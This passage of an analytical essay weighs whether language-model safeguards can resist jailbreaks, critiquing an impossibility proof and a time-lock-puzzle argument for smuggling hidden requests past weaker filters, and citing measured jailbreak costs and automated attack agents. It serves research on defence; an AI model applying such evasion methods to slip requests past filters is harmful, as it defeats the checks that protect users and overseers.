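They still thought a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program robust, because learning to resist any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks had taken 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They proposed finding attacks faster, training against many different opponents, and updating the defender while attackers are still learning. Researchers have since tried all three with language models, through attacks on activations, the varied defenders in GPT-Red's training, and filters that developers retrain after release. Language models also have an advantage over KataGo because developers can give them a written warning.

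### Vassilev's proof

Some researchers argue that no amount of spending could make a model completely robust. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by a NIST scientist, offers a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to NIST's summary, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails resists every adversarial prompt.

The proof starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. The argument then runs as follows:

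1. Pick a number $n$ and take the statement "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, and print the first such prompt it found.
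4. That program is short. Only the number $n$ in it varies, and writing $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. For a large $n$, a program shorter than $n$ bits would therefore print a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

The checker can never verify some true statements about forbidden prompts, so Vassilev concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

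That conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail doesn't have to settle it to decide whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample, since it is finite and no attack gets past it. It is useless, but the premises don't require guardrails to let ordinary requests through.

Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for a finite number of prompts. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The theorem then holds because the checker doesn't accept a false statement, which is not a security failure.

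The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Vassilev also argues informally that language offers endless ways to disguise a request, so a finite list of rules will miss some of them. The long record of successful attacks supports this much better than the proof does. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof either, is to red-team constantly, update regularly and prepare for quick recovery, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as NIST quotes him.

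### Filters that are weaker than the model

The cryptographic argument by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, is more careful about its premises. It concerns a filter that screens prompts before they reach a language model, under four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Its developer can query the model while building it, but the filter can't read the model's internal workings.
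- It must let innocent prompts through, and there are many different ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to open.

They prove that there is then a model, and a way of attacking it, for which no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. An innocent prompt can be worded in many equally good ways. The attacker uses a time-lock puzzle to choose the wording, so that the prompt looks ordinary but contains a hidden request. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

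Unlike Vassilev's premises, these rule out a filter that blocks everything, and the conclusion follows from them. But the conclusion covers only a model built to decode such puzzles, a setup Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They reply that flaws once considered artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. In a more realistic case, a strong model can sometimes decode a disguised request that a small filter can't.

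Developers can avoid some of the assumptions. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so it isn't limited to the text of the prompt. Ball and colleagues' separate theorem about output filters covers even filters that use more compute than the model. But it applies only when harm is difficult to recognise in the output, whereas a program can easily check whether the email assistant has forwarded a password-reset code.

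### A successful attack may be cheap or unaffordable

Even a correct proof that an attack exists wouldn't show that anyone could find it in practice. A correct guess exists for both a four-digit bicycle lock and a 128-bit encryption key. Opening the lock takes at most 10,000 guesses, but trying every possible key would take about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion guesses a second.

Ball and colleagues show that, on their specially built model, an attacker can write a disguised prompt in about the same time as an innocent one. Nobody has proved anything similar about the models people use. The security of those models depends on how much effort attacks are measured to take, and language models are much closer to the bicycle lock. Attackers can also learn from near misses instead of guessing blindly.

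### Evidence that attacks cost more

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that, for requests about biological misuse, this time rose fortyfold between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

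More recent results support the same conclusion for the best-defended models. In a 2026 search, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 cheaply but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending over 200 times as much. Anthropic's testers found several universal jailbreaks for its earlier filters but none for its latest design.

These gains seem to come from work on safeguards rather than from larger models. Davies reports that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort and money companies put into their defences.

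### Evidence that they don't

The effort needed to break models has risen unevenly, and attackers can choose where to attack. In Davies's figures, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. For the latest models from different companies, Davies gives times from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Someone who wants an answer that several models could give only has to break the easiest one.

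Hours of expert work are also becoming a poor measure of how hard a defence is to break, because attackers can automate the search for attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than people did, and Google's agent swarm broke many more scenarios when a stronger model ran it. A defence that delays an expert for seven hours may delay a program for much less time, and the program can attack many targets at once.

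Once one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating the search. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and a thousand people use it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. If the developer blocks it after ten people have used it, the average is 42 minutes. Fast updates can therefore increase the effort per attacker even if they don't make the next jailbreak harder to find.

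These figures don't show whether defenders get a better return than attackers, because developers rarely publish what their safeguards cost to build. On a plot like the one by Howe and colleagues, a fortyfold rise in the cost of attack would give a slope well above 1 if developers had doubled their spending on defence, but about 0.8 if they had increased it a hundredfold.
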